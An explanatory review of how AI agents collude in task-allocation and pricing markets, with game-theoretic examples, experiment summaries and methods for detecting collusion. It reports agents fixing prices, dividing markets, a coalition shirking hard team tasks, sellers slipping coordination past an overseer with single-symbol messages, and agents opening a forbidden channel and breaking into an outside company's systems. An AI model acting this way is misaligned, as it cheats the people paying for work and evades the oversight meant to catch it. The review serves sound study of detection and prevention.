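# Collusion among AI agents in task allocation: how it arises, how it is detected, and what anti-collusion measures do to cooperation

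## When is cooperation between AI agents collusion?

AI agents are programs that take actions towards a goal over many steps, and most now run on large language models. When several agents work on one job, or meet in a marketplace on behalf of different owners, they need a rule for who does what and, if money changes hands, for what pay. In this arrangement, a task-allocation market, agents may bid for tasks, negotiate over them or volunteer. The market works better when agents cooperate by keeping promises, sharing the load and returning favours. The same habits allow some of them to collude, which roughly means coordinating for their own benefit at the expense of whoever pays for the work or shares it. Researchers disagree about when cooperation becomes collusion, and much of the disagreement is over whether collusion has to be secret or intended.

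### The contract net and its descendants

The contract net protocol is the classic scheme for dividing work among programs. Smith (1980), in *The Contract Net Protocol*, devised it for networks of computers that had to solve a problem together without a central controller. A computer with a task to hand out, called the manager, announces a short description of the task, the conditions a bidder must meet, the information a bid should contain and a deadline for bids. Computers that meet the conditions compare the announcement with others they have received and bid on the task that suits them best. The manager ranks the bids and awards the contract, which it can do before the deadline if it receives a good enough bid. The winner, called the contractor, does the task and reports the result. These roles apply only to that contract, so a contractor can split its task, announce the pieces and act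 as their manager.

Smith's example was a network of sensors that mapped vehicle traffic. Managers with computing power but no sensors announced that they needed signal data from a certain area. Each sensor station waited to hear from several managers and sent a bid to the nearest one, and each manager then picked a set of stations that covered its area. The bids listed positions and sensor types but no price, and a station had nothing to gain by exaggerating, since all the machines were helping to build the same map. Zlotkin and Rosenschein's *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains* distinguishes this kind of negotiation, which assigns tasks within a system that has a single measure of success, from negotiation between agents that serve distinct parties and have no common measure.

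Language-model agents now bid for tasks both when they serve the same user and when they compete for their own earnings. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a modern contract net for agents serving one user, in which contractors answer an announcement with an estimated completion time, their confidence and the resources they need. *Agora* (Zhou, Leonardis and Feng, 2026), also designed to serve one user, auctions individual steps of a reasoning problem to models and tools, and allocates them by calibrated competence rather than the confidence a bidder reports. In the simulated freelance market of *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025), each agent is instructed to maximise its own earnings, and clients choose by price and reputation.

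Liu, Shang and Jin (2026), in *Diagon*, built a fuller market, with 25 agents running on five different language models. Each agent receives tasks from its owner but may not do them itself, so it posts them and the others submit sealed bids, each with a price and a written proposal. The poster picks a winner, inspects the finished work and pays at least half the bid, with the rest at its discretion. The payment goes into the histories that agents consult before their next deal. Every six rounds the market removes the poorest agent and copies the richest. Over time, some agents drifted into posting and others into contracting, and pairs formed that traded in both directions. Such a pair may be doing good work for each other, or it may have fallen into passing jobs back and forth at prices an outsider would not get. The trading pattern alone is not enough to tell which.

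### One buyer and three contractors

To illustrate the difficulty, suppose a buyer posts one task per round and will pay up to 100. Three contractors, A, B and C, can each do it at a cost of 60. Bids move in steps of 5, the lowest bid wins, and ties are broken at random.

Suppose all three bid 100. Each wins a third of the time and earns 40 when it does, which averages 13.33 per round. But if one contractor drops to 95, it wins for certain and earns 35. Undercutting is also more profitable at every level down to 70, where a contractor expects 3.33 from the three-way tie and would get 5 by bidding 65. No contractor gains by moving from 65, because a bid of 60 wins the task for no profit and a bid of 70 loses it. Honest competition therefore settles at 65, with an average profit of 1.67 each. If the contractors form a ring and all keep bidding 100, each earns eight times as much, and the buyer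 pays 35 more for the same work.

### Competing definitions

That ring is clearly collusive, but definitions differ over which of its features make it so. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey by more than forty researchers, finds no universal definition. According to the survey, the word generally refers to secretive cooperation at the expense of others, and the classic cases also break some law, rule or ethical standard. *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (2025), a study of malicious agents on social media and shopping platforms, defines collusion in this traditional way, as two or more agents secretly coordinating, departing from the rules the designer intended, and benefiting at the expense of others.

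Secrecy is the weakest part of the definition. If collusion requires secrecy, A, B and C collude when they agree by private message to bid 100, but not when they publicly announce the same bids, even though the buyer pays 35 too much either way. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes how container-shipping companies signalled future price rises to one another through public announcements, and how the European Commission responded by making them stop publishing non-binding price intentions. The definition in *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* also covers coordination without direct communication, where it is hard to see what secrecy could mean, since the agents have no message to hide. Secrecy seems better treated as evidence of collusion than as a requirement, because contractors who hide an arrangement from the buyer probably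 expect the buyer to object.

Hammond and colleagues define collusion as unwanted cooperation between AI systems, without requiring intent or secrecy. They argue that one can hardly ascribe an intention to a basic trading algorithm. They also note that agents may be jointly misaligned, meaning that they share an interest in cooperating on something their deployers do not want, so they never have to overcome a temptation to compete. For language models, Idowu and colleagues add that an investigator can almost never show whether an agent meant to coordinate or stumbled into behaviour that happened to be profitable. A court deciding whether to punish someone may still have good reason to look for intent, but a buyer who wants to stop overpaying has much less. Defining collusion as unwanted cooperation, however, does not specify whose wishes count.

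Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Colosseum*, a framework for auditing teams of agents that are supposed to work towards a common goal, settle that by reference to the system's designer. For them collusion occurs when a subset of agents, the coalition, coordinates to steer the system towards outcomes misaligned with the objective the designer gave it. They turn this into a measurement. Let F be the designer's objective, x* the allocation that the agents reach in normal operation, and x′ the allocation that results when the coalition makes its choices and everyone else sticks to a baseline. A coalition of two or more is Δ-collusive, for some positive number Δ, if

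F(x*) − F(x′) ≥ Δ.

In the example, F can be the buyer's saving, which is 100 minus the price. F is 35 under competition and 0 under the ring, so the ring is Δ-collusive for every Δ up to 35. A large advantage of this test is that an auditor can apply it without reading any messages or guessing at motives.

It also has drawbacks. The auditor needs to know the normal outcome, but a buyer who has dealt only with the ring has never seen the honest price of 65. The inequality also holds for two agents who merely blunder, so only the word "coordinates" in the verbal definition excludes mistakes. The designer's objective may also conflict with the interests of the people the system serves. If the company that runs the marketplace takes a 10% commission and built the system to maximise commissions, it earns 6.50 on an honest contract and 10 on a rigged one, so the ring improves the outcome by the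 designer's measure.

Defining collusion as harm to a third party covers that case, but is far too broad on its own. If A and B pool their tools, cut their cost to 50 and bid 55, C never wins again. C is worse off and the buyer saves 10, and most people would call this good competition. The definition should therefore count losses to the buyer, or to teammates who have to do the work the coalition shirks, but not losses to a rival who was beaten by a better offer.

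For task allocation, the most useful definition combines these pieces. Collusion is coordination by some agents that benefits them and harms a third party, in the sense just given, or the objective the system was built to serve. The definition doesn't require secrecy or intent, but it does require coordination, because agents also bid too high for innocent reasons. In *MarketBench*, Fradkin and Krishnan (2026) asked six language models to predict their success on 93 software repairs. The models solved between 75% and 81% of them, while their average predictions ranged from 61% to 93%. Such errors directly affect prices. In the paper's simulated auction, an agent's break-even bid is its token cost plus the expected penalty for failure, all divided by its chance of success. With a token cost of $0.10 and the paper's penalty of $2, an agent that correctly estimates its chance at 80% breaks even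 at about $0.63. If it wrongly estimates 60%, its break-even bid rises to $1.50. Several underconfident agents could therefore produce a high price without coordinating.

### Taking turns

Idowu and colleagues call the difficulty of telling beneficial cooperation from harmful collusion the boundary problem. It is clearest in turn-taking. Suppose contractors A, B and C take turns winning tasks, with the winner bidding 65 and the other two bidding 70. In a team, this is a sensible way to share work, because random tie-breaking would sometimes give one contractor three jobs in a row while the others sat idle. But a colluding ring can use the same rota with a winning bid of 100 and the other two bids at 105, which the buyer would refuse anyway. In procurement this is called bid rotation, and investigators treat it as a warning sign.

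| Arrangement | Order of winners | Price | Average profit per contractor | Extra cost to the buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | random | 65 | 1.67 | 0 |
| Fair rota | A, B, C in turn | 65 | 1.67 | 0 |
| Ring without a rota | random | 100 | 13.33 | 35 |
| Ring with a rota | A, B, C in turn | 100 | 13.33 | 35 |

The order of winners shows only whether the contractors are taking turns. The price is better evidence of collusion, but only for someone who knows the contractors' costs. If their costs had risen from 60 to 95, honest bidding would also settle at 100, and a buyer who saw only the bids could not distinguish it from collusion.

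The rota at 65 is not always harmless either. It costs the buyer nothing here because the three contractors are interchangeable. But if C can do one task for 50, competition lets C win it at 60. A rota that gives the task to A at 65 costs the buyer 5 more and uses 10 more in resources. The contractors may cause this small harm even if they mean well.

### Repeated dealings

Even the fair rota takes some restraint, since a contractor waiting its turn could bid 65 and win the task half the time. An agent that cares only about its own profit has no reason to hold back in a single round, but it may in a repeated game, where the same players meet many times and can react to earlier rounds.

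The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much a pay-off in the next round is worth relative to the same pay-off now. A pay-off two rounds ahead has weight δ², and a steady profit of 1 per round, starting now, is worth 1/(1 − δ) in total. With δ at 0.9, that total is 10, so a contractor values its place in the ring at about 133 and its place in honest competition at about 17. The factor can represent an agent's patience or the probability of another round. In *Diagon*, the market removes the poorest agent every six rounds, so future profits count for little to an agent near the bottom.

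A player using a trigger strategy cooperates until someone deviates and then punishes, so deviating now puts the gains from later cooperation at risk. In the example, each contractor bids 100 as long as the others do, and goes back to 65 once anyone has bid less. In the harshest version the punishment is permanent, while in milder ones the contractors return to 100 after some rounds. Such a ring holds only if the contractors give enough weight to later rounds and can notice that someone has undercut them.

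Useful cooperation can also rest on trigger strategies. A *Diagon* contractor uses one when it refuses further work from a poster who paid only half its last bid, and honest contractors gain from this. Zlotkin and Rosenschein list stability among the properties a designer should want in negotiation rules, meaning that no agent has an incentive to depart from the agreed strategy. A ring that punishes undercutting is stable in this sense. Reciprocity means making one's own cooperation depend on how others have behaved, towards oneself (direct) or towards third parties (indirect). Reputation is a record of an agent's past conduct that others consult before dealing with it.

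The contractors can collude explicitly or tacitly. Collusion is explicit if it rests on a stated agreement, as when A writes to B and C to propose 100. It is tacit if the agents sustain it without stating any agreement, as when A bids 100 and loses for a few rounds until the others follow. The distinction matters in competition law, which generally leaves parallel pricing alone unless there is further evidence of an agreement. Hammond and colleagues doubt that the distinction will hold for AI agents, whose communication can take forms very unlike human speech. They also note that two agents' decisions can be correlated because of a common cause. Three contractors that run on the same model with the same instructions might all bid 100 in the first round without having exchanged anything. In one environment that Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) examined in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion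 Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, collusion arose without instruction. The agents put the coordination into words in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes, so a definition that required a stated agreement would have missed nearly all of them.

### How to judge a detector

Agents may never state that they are colluding, so someone has to infer it from their bids, their messages or the internal workings of their models. A detector computes a score from this data and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. Its detection rate, or power, is the share of collusive cases it flags, and its false-alarm rate, or type-I error rate, is the share of honest cases it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

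A buyer can't judge how far to trust an alarm from the detection rate and false-alarm rate alone, because that also depends on how common collusion is. Suppose 10 in 1,000 allocations are collusive, and a detector flags 90% of collusive allocations and 5% of honest ones. It flags 9 collusive allocations and about 50 honest ones, so roughly five in six alarms are false. A buyer who bans every flagged group would mostly ban honest contractors.

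Researchers use AUROC to compare detectors without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a detector gives a random collusive case a higher score than a random honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If two collusive cases score 0.9 and 0.4 and two honest ones score 0.6 and 0.3, the collusive case scores higher in three of the four pairs, and the AUROC is 0.75. Using a detector with a high AUROC still requires choosing a threshold, and a threshold that works well in one market may work badly in another.

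When groups of agents deal repeatedly, the detector usually does not know which agents might be colluding. Three contractors can form four possible coalitions (three pairs and the full trio), and ten can form 1,013. Rose and colleagues point out that one can find that some group is colluding without learning which group it is, and they know of no single test that is best against every possible group.

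A buyer who tests after every round also gets many chances to raise a false alarm. If the false-alarm rate is 5% per round and the rounds are independent, an honest group has a 64% chance of setting off at least one alarm in twenty rounds. Rose and colleagues describe a remedy from sequential statistics. After each round, the detector calculates how probable everything seen so far would be under collusion and divides that by how probable it would be under honest play. It raises the alarm only when this ratio reaches 1/α, where α is the false-alarm rate the buyer will accept over the whole run. For a rate of 5%, the ratio has to reach 20, and if the model of honest play is right, an honest group has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching it, however long the dealings last. Confirming collusion this way generally takes more rounds than a single test at a length fixed in advance, and the buyer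 overpays in each of them.

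## How does collusion arise when agents bid for work?

The ring of three contractors who all bid 100 is profitable for its members, but any of them could earn more in a single round by bidding 95 and taking the whole task. Game theory gives the condition under which the ring can last despite this incentive. Experiments with pricing programs and language models give some idea of whether agents form such arrangements.

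### When the ring holds

Suppose the contractors use the harshest trigger strategy, so that a single undercut sends everyone back to 65 for good. A contractor that stays in the ring earns 40/3 a round, which is worth (40/3)/(1 − δ) in total, where δ is the discount factor. One that bids 95 earns 35 at once and 5/3 in every later round. Staying is at least as good if

(40/3)/(1 − δ) ≥ 35 + (5/3)δ/(1 − δ).

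Multiplying through by 1 − δ and collecting terms gives (100/3)δ ≥ 65/3, so the ring is stable if δ is at least 0.65. If δ is just the probability of another round, this condition is easy to meet, because the contractors need only expect to meet about three times in all.

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, derive the same condition in general form for two sellers. The lowest discount factor that sustains collusion is

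(undercutting profit − colluding profit) / (undercutting profit − competitive profit).

With n contractors, each one's expected profit falls to 40/n in the ring and 5/n in competition, while an undercutter still earns 35. The minimum discount factor that sustains the ring becomes (35n − 40)/(35n − 5), which is about 0.83 for six contractors and 0.90 for ten. A ring that bids lower needs slightly less patience. For example, three contractors who bid 80 rather than 100 need a discount factor of 0.625.

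The ring also needs to notice cheating. Keppo and colleagues extend their model to a rival who detects an undercut only some of the time. In the example, their formula raises the threshold from 0.65 to 0.79 if an undercut goes unnoticed half the time. When bids are sealed and the buyer announces only the winner, a contractor who bid 100 and lost can't tell whether it lost the draw or someone undercut it. A rota solves this problem, since anyone who wins out of turn has obviously cheated, but it requires more patient contractors. The contractor that has just won must wait two rounds for its next 40, and it will bid 95 in the meantime unless δ is at least about 0.76.

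These figures are based on the assumptions that the contractors have equal costs, no newcomer bids 90, the buyer keeps paying 100, and nobody knows which round is the last. If the contractors did know, each would undercut in the last round. They would then have nothing to lose by undercutting in the round before, and by the same reasoning they would undercut in every earlier round.

The condition shows only that a ring can last once it exists. Honest bidding at 65 is also stable, however patient the contractors are. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, make the general point that the theory of repeated games describes which outcomes agents could sustain, but doesn't predict which one a given learning process will reach. Experiments are needed to find that out.

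### Programs that learned to punish

Most experiments involve sellers who set prices for a product, not contractors who bid for a task. The products usually differ slightly, so a seller with a lower price attracts more customers but not all of them. The competitive price is the price at which no seller can gain by changing its price alone, and the monopoly price maximises the sellers' joint profit.

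Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, put two Q-learning programs in such a market. A Q-learning program keeps a table estimating the long-run profit from each price it could charge, given both sellers' previous prices. After each round, it updates the estimate for the price it chose, using the profit it just made plus the discounted value of the best option in the new situation. It usually picks the price with the highest estimate, but sometimes picks one at random. According to Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, such programs settled above the competitive price without communicating. They also learned to punish a price cut and then return to the high price, the milder kind of trigger strategy.

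Researchers still dispute what these high prices mean. Lee cites work suggesting that some of them come from programs that stopped experimenting too early, and other work in which the result depends on whether a program also learns from the prices it did not charge. The learning is also very slow. Keppo and colleagues trained Q-learning programs until the programs' preferred prices had stayed the same for 100,000 rounds, and few groups of contractors will ever bid against each other that many times.

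Language models need far less practice. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested GPT-4 agents in the same kind of market for 300 rounds, instructing them to maximise long-run profit. According to Lee, the agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level, and the plans they wrote between rounds suggested they were worried about price wars.

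### Sellers who can talk

Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, let sellers message each other in a double auction, where buyers post bids, sellers post asks, and a trade occurs when a bid meets or exceeds an ask. Five buyers and five sellers, all language-model agents, traded for 30 rounds. Each agent could trade one lot of metal per round, worth 100 to a buyer and 80 to a seller. The main experiments used GPT-4.1 and consisted of 20 sessions, ten with messages between sellers and ten without.

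The average trade price was 90.52 when sellers could message each other and 87.71 when they could not, but the 95% confidence intervals overlap, so the difference may be due to chance. There is clearer evidence that the sellers tried to coordinate. A second model graded their private reasoning, without seeing the messages, and found significantly more coordination when they could talk. Their asking prices also became more alike over time.

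Messaging did not raise the sellers' total profit, which averaged 451 with messages and 613 without, though the intervals for these averages also overlap. Dividing profit by the average margin suggests that the sellers closed roughly 43 of 150 possible trades with messages and 79 without. The sellers who exchanged messages seem to have held out for prices that the buyers wouldn't pay.

The study's benchmark is also somewhat arbitrary. Agrawal and colleagues take 90 as the competitive price because it is halfway between the two valuations, but with equal numbers of buyers and sellers, any price from 80 to 100 would clear this market. A price above 90 means that sellers gained more than buyers, not necessarily that competition failed.

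An overseer agent then scored the sellers' messages for collusion, and the sellers were told in their instructions that colluders would lose their trading licences. After the overseer gave a top score, every seller was limited to five characters per message. The average price fell to 86.24, clearly below the 90.52 average when sellers talked unobserved. Some sellers still tried to collude by sending single symbols, such as a downward arrow, which the others could read as a suggestion to lower prices.

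Pressure from management, by contrast, raised prices. In some sessions the sellers' instructions included a message from the company's chief executive, who threatened to decommission any agent that failed to keep healthy margins. The average price rose to 96.26, and adding the overseer barely changed it (96.16). These prices don't establish that the sellers colluded despite oversight, because the message also told each seller that management was tracking the average price of its closed trades. That gave each seller a reason to hold out for a higher price whatever the others did. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that the sellers may have been reluctant to cut prices even if they weren't colluding.

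Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes more blatant collusion among three to eight agents, each instructed to maximise its own profit, selling goods that cost them all the same. When they had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately. In the first round, one agent warned the others against a price war and said it was "happy to coordinate who covers which niches". By the third round, the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

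### High prices without messages

Anthropic also removed every direct channel between the agents, and they matched each other's prices to the penny through a public listings board. Anthropic describes this as collusion, but matching prices are weak evidence by themselves, because honest contractors in the example also end up with identical bids, at 65. The price level would show whether the agents colluded, but Anthropic doesn't report price levels or the number of runs.

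Anthropic's explanation is that agents running on the same model tend to make the same choices, so the usual rivalry disappears. This tendency can also hurt colluding agents. In another Anthropic experiment, agents that could communicate played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both lose if both do it. They all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which ruined their earnings.

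Bichler and colleagues studied a market that is closer to bidding for work, because the lowest price takes all the sales and a tie splits them. Competition in such a market should drive prices almost down to cost, and most of the trial-and-error learning programs they tested reached that level. But language-model agents that named a price every round and saw the full record of recent rounds, including their rival's prices, kept prices well above cost. Other agents saw only a summary of their own results and updated their probabilities over possible prices every 25 rounds. When these agents played each other, their prices fell to the bottom of the range.

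To find out which of these differences mattered, Bichler and colleagues varied them separately in a market with differentiated products. Hiding the rival's prices and summarising the history lowered prices most, while asking for probabilities instead of a single price made little difference. Each variant had only five runs and the results varied widely, so the effect sizes are uncertain. The direction of the effects fits the theory, since an agent that can't see its rival's prices can't easily follow an increase or punish a cut.

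### Markets that mix models

Most of these experiments used copies of a single model, but contractors with different owners will often run on different models. Lee tested combinations of the cheapest current versions of Gemini, Claude, GPT and DeepSeek, with reasoning set to the minimum, in a market with four sellers and no communication. Lee ran each combination 20 times, for 200 rounds each time. The collusion index in the table is 0 if sellers earn the competitive profit and 1 if they earn the monopoly profit. The competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. A run counts as settled if prices barely changed over the last 50 rounds.

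| Sellers | Collusion index | Average price | Settled runs (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 16 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 |

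Mixing models did not reliably reduce collusion. The collusion index averaged 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in single-model markets, a difference that is not statistically significant. The choice of models mattered more. Gemini always opened at 3.00, the highest opening price on average, and markets that paired it with Claude or DeepSeek had a higher collusion index than the average of the two models' single-model markets (0.92 against 0.76 with Claude, and 0.73 against 0.48 with DeepSeek). The market with one seller of each model was much more competitive. On Lee's main test, however, none of the effects of mixing remains statistically significant after correction for seven comparisons.

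Sellers can charge high prices without colluding. The GPT sellers' prices drifted above the monopoly level, so customers paid more than a cartel would have charged, yet the sellers earned less than they would have by competing. This isn't collusion as defined here, because the sellers did not benefit. Similarly, in 4 of the 20 all-Gemini runs, prices stayed at the opening level of 3.00 and each seller made less than half the competitive profit, though the agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

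Punishment did little or nothing to sustain the high prices that were profitable. After round 30, a Gemini seller that a rival had newly undercut lowered its own price in the next round only 22% of the time, and a Claude seller 18%. If an undercut ended the ring of three contractors only one time in five, the ring would need a discount factor of 0.90 instead of 0.65 to keep colluding. These sellers seem to have kept prices high mostly because they stopped experimenting, which is close to the objection critics raised against the Q-learning results.

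Agents that rarely retaliate are easy to exploit. In markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers, the Gemini sellers charged 1.85 on average and the DeepSeek sellers 1.79. That six-cent difference gave DeepSeek an index of 0.87 and Gemini 0.59. Lee compares this to the theory of price leadership, in which the firm that keeps the price high earns less than followers that charge slightly less. An investigator looking for the agent that raised the price would therefore find one of those that gained least.

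### Is collusion fragile?

Keppo and colleagues argue that collusion between language-model agents is fragile because it depends on similarities that real competitors rarely share. Their main experiments paired agents that used a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. They ran each condition ten times, for up to 1,000 rounds per run, and set each agent's patience by writing a discount factor into its prompt.

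Prices rose furthest above the competitive level when both agents were patient and could see each other's past prices. Two patient agents, with a discount factor of 0.95, settled 22% above the competitive price, while two agents with a discount factor of 0, which ignore future profit, priced competitively. When one agent was patient and the other was not, they settled 10% above the competitive price. Two patient agents settled 7% above it when only one could see its rival's past prices. A patient agent paired with a Q-learning program never settled, and by the last round the lower of their two prices was only 2% to 8% above the competitive price. A difference in model size had little effect on the final price. A 32-billion-parameter agent and a 14-billion-parameter agent still settled 21% above the competitive price, although they took more than twice as long to get there.

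These effects are in the direction the theory predicts, but collusion held up better than the word "fragile" suggests. With one impatient seller, theory predicts a complete return to competition, but nearly half the mark-up remained. Keppo and colleagues also repeated some conditions with a more capable model, GPT-5-mini, in five runs each. Two patient agents priced 57% above the competitive level. Mixing patient and impatient agents reduced this mark-up only to 36%, and giving agents unequal access to data reduced it only to 42%. All three prices were higher than the monopoly price, so part of the mark-up may be overshooting of the kind Lee found.

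The results on the number of sellers need a correction. Keppo and colleagues compare every price with 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. But the competitive price falls as sellers join, and Lee, who uses the same demand formula, gives 1.33 for four. The table recalculates each mark-up using the competitive price for that number of sellers. The competitive prices for three and five sellers come from the same formula.

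| Patient sellers | Average price | Mark-up reported by Keppo and colleagues | Competitive price for that number | Recalculated mark-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 22% | 1.47 | 22% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 36% | 1.37 | 46% |
| 4 | 1.63 | 11% | 1.33 | 23% |
| 5 | 1.51 | 3% | 1.31 | 15% |

Three sellers colluded no less than two, since 2.00 is exactly the monopoly price for three by the same formula. Larger groups had more trouble coordinating. Four sellers needed 542 rounds to settle, compared with 195 for two, and five never settled within 1,000. But five sellers still charged noticeably more than they would have under honest competition.

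Prompts may matter as much as numbers. Lee notes that seemingly harmless changes of wording altered how far prices rose in experiments by Fish and colleagues, though Keppo and colleagues point out that prices stayed above the competitive level under every wording. A direct instruction not to collude had a much larger effect on GPT-5-mini, cutting the average price set by two patient agents from 2.31 to 1.04, when the cost was 1.00. But Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), as summarised by Lee, found that a prohibition in the prompt did not reduce collusion in a market where pairs of agents chose quantities. The two experiments differ in their markets, their wording and most of their models, so it is hard to say which result is more typical.

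Differences between agents usually lower the price they can sustain by colluding, but often leave it above the competitive level. Collusion seems most fragile when agents are impatient or can't see each other's prices, and when one of them runs on a quite different kind of algorithm. A few patient agents who can see each other's prices are the most likely to sustain it, even if their models come from different companies, so using several vendors' models is not much of a safeguard by itself.

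### From setting prices to bidding for tasks

Some of this evidence applies to task allocation better than the rest. The biggest difference is that a task usually goes to one contractor, whereas in Lee's market a seller that undercuts three colluding rivals wins only some of their customers. The demand formula implies that four sellers can sustain the monopoly price with a discount factor of about 0.56. Four contractors in the example need 0.74, so colluding bidders must be more patient than colluding sellers.

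Price leadership also works differently when agents bid for tasks. A Gemini seller that charged six cents more than its rivals still made sales, but a contractor that always bids slightly more than the others never gets any work. A ring of bidders has to share the tasks by tying, taking turns or paying each other off, which requires more coordination than leaving a price unchanged. Experiments by Bichler and colleagues show that language-model agents can keep prices up even when the seller with the lowest price gets every sale, but tied sellers in that market split the sales, which is impossible when a buyer has only one job to give.

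Most pricing experiments represent buyers with only a demand formula. A buyer agent, by contrast, can refuse a bid, repost the task or invite a new bidder. The double auctions suggest that this matters, since sellers who held out for higher prices seem to have made fewer trades. Tasks also vary more than products, and when every job has a different cost, it is harder for contractors to agree on a price and to recognise an undercut. In *Diagon*, up to 24 agents can bid for each task. By the formula for the example, a ring of all 24 would need a discount factor of about 0.96. A smaller ring would lose every task on which an outsider made a better offer.

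Some features of task markets make collusion easier. Contractors with a rare skill may repeatedly meet the same two or three rivals. Many platforms publish past prices so that buyers can compare offers, which also lets contractors see who has undercut whom. Contractors can also divide the work instead of fixing its price, as the agent in Anthropic's experiment proposed when it mentioned niches. In an experiment by Lin and colleagues (2024), described by Lee, two language-model firms sold two goods, and each firm could make one of them more cheaply than its rival could. Without communicating, each firm withdrew from the good that the other made at lower cost. Contractors who did the same would look like sensible specialists, and the buyer would find out only when each began to charge more for work nobody else bid on.

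## Can agents that work for a common goal collude?

Agents working as a team for one user can collude even though, unlike contractors, they have no prices to fix and are all supposed to want the same result. They have to divide the work, and some tasks are easier than others or earn more credit. Two members can keep the good tasks and leave the rest to a third, or approve each other's work without checking it. Unsanctioned coordination also happens outside experiments on collusion. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training agents not to collude, describes agents that were supposed to work in isolation but found a way to exchange messages and broke into an outside company's systems together.

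### A coalition without prices

Suppose agents A, B and C must each take one of three software tickets: a code review, a test and a new feature. A finished ticket earns 10 points minus the effort it takes, also measured in points. The review takes 1 point of effort and the test takes 2, whichever agent does them. The feature takes 3 for A, which has the right skills, and 9 for B or C. The best allocation therefore gives the feature to A. If A and B privately agree to take the two easy tickets, C is left with the feature.

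| Agent | Best allocation | Reward | Coalition's allocation | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | feature | 7 | test | 8 |
| B | test | 8 | review | 9 |
| C | review | 9 | feature | 1 |
| Team | | 24 | | 18 |

A and B gain one point each, and the team loses 6. They would do this only if they cared enough about their own rewards. Nakamura and colleagues, whose *Colosseum* framework defines collusion by such a drop in the designer's objective, describe a partly misaligned agent as maximising

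(1 − λ) × (the team's objective) + λ × (the coalition's objective),

where λ is 0 for a loyal agent and 1 for one that ignores the team. If the coalition's objective is the combined reward of A and B, the best allocation is worth 24 − 9λ to them and their own is worth 18 − λ, so they collude only if λ is above 0.75. If the feature cost C 5 instead of 9, the team would lose only 2 and the threshold would fall to 0.5. Agents that are only slightly disloyal will therefore collude first where they do little damage.

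An agent may give weight to a coalition's interests because someone instructed it to, because the system scores each agent separately, or because its feedback rewards something other than what the designer wanted.

### Measuring regret

Nakamura and colleagues model teamwork as a distributed constraint optimisation problem. Each agent controls one or more variables, such as which ticket it takes, and picks a value for each from a finite list. The objective is a sum of functions that each depend on some of these variables. The agents exchange messages to find values that maximise this sum. Because the objective is an explicit formula, an auditor can calculate, without rerunning the agents, what a different choice would have scored.

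*Colosseum* has three settings. In the ticket setting, named after the tracking software Jira, the score adds points for finished and urgent tickets and subtracts points for the work involved and for duplicate claims. The work penalty for a ticket is its effort divided by how well the agent's skills match it, plus an extra amount if the ticket takes longer than the agent has available. In the hospital setting, department agents schedule patients' treatment while another agent, the provisioner, distributes scarce supplies. In the meeting setting, agents choose time slots to maximise attendance.

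Overall regret, which is 6 in the example, is the gap between the best possible total and the total the team achieved. An individual agent's regret is the most it could have gained by changing its own choice while the others kept theirs. Coalition advantage is the average regret of the outsiders minus the average regret of the coalition. Suppose agents that claim the same task each lose 5. C earned 1 and could have earned 4 by also claiming the review, so its regret is 3. A and B could not have done better, so their regret is 0 and the coalition advantage is 3.

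An auditor who relied on coalition advantage alone could miss a coalition that got to the good tickets first. In the same example, if the loss from a duplicate claim were 8 or more, C would have had no better choice once B had taken the review. C's regret and the coalition advantage would both be 0, although the team would still have lost 6.

### A private channel as a test

To see whether agents collude without encouragement, Nakamura and colleagues gave two randomly chosen team members a private channel, without changing the task or instructions or hinting at collusion. A judge model, GPT-5.4, scored the conversations for collusion from 0 to 5. In a second condition, they also instructed the pair to maximise its combined reward. Using 19 models, they compared both conditions with teams that had only a public channel.

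| Change from teams without a private channel | Channel only | Channel and instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition advantage rose | 11 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |
| Judge's score rose by at least 1 | 2 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |

The increases in 11 models are weaker evidence than they look, because about half would show some increase even if the channel had no effect. Averaged over all models, the channel alone raised coalition advantage by 0.31 (95% confidence interval −0.52 to 1.19), so the experiment doesn't establish that agents with a private channel generally start allocating work in their own favour. GPT-4.1-mini may be an exception. In a longer test with 50 random seeds, its coalition advantage rose by 2.18 (0.07 to 4.30), but Nakamura and colleagues had picked this model because its increase was large in the first test.

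The channel did change how agents talked, raising the judge's score by 0.51 on average (0.35 to 0.71). But some of this talk may be innocent. In an example from Nakamura and colleagues, an agent privately claims a high-priority task that suits its skills, suggests a lower-cost one for its partner, and proposes that they avoid duplicates, which a good teammate might also do. The researchers also acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of secrecy from that of having more room to talk.

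Comparing the judge with human raters also does not settle whether the talk was harmful. Three people rated 36 transcripts, and the judge agreed with their consensus about as well as an individual rater did. The judge seemed to do worse on one of the three scoring scales, but 36 transcripts are too few to be sure.

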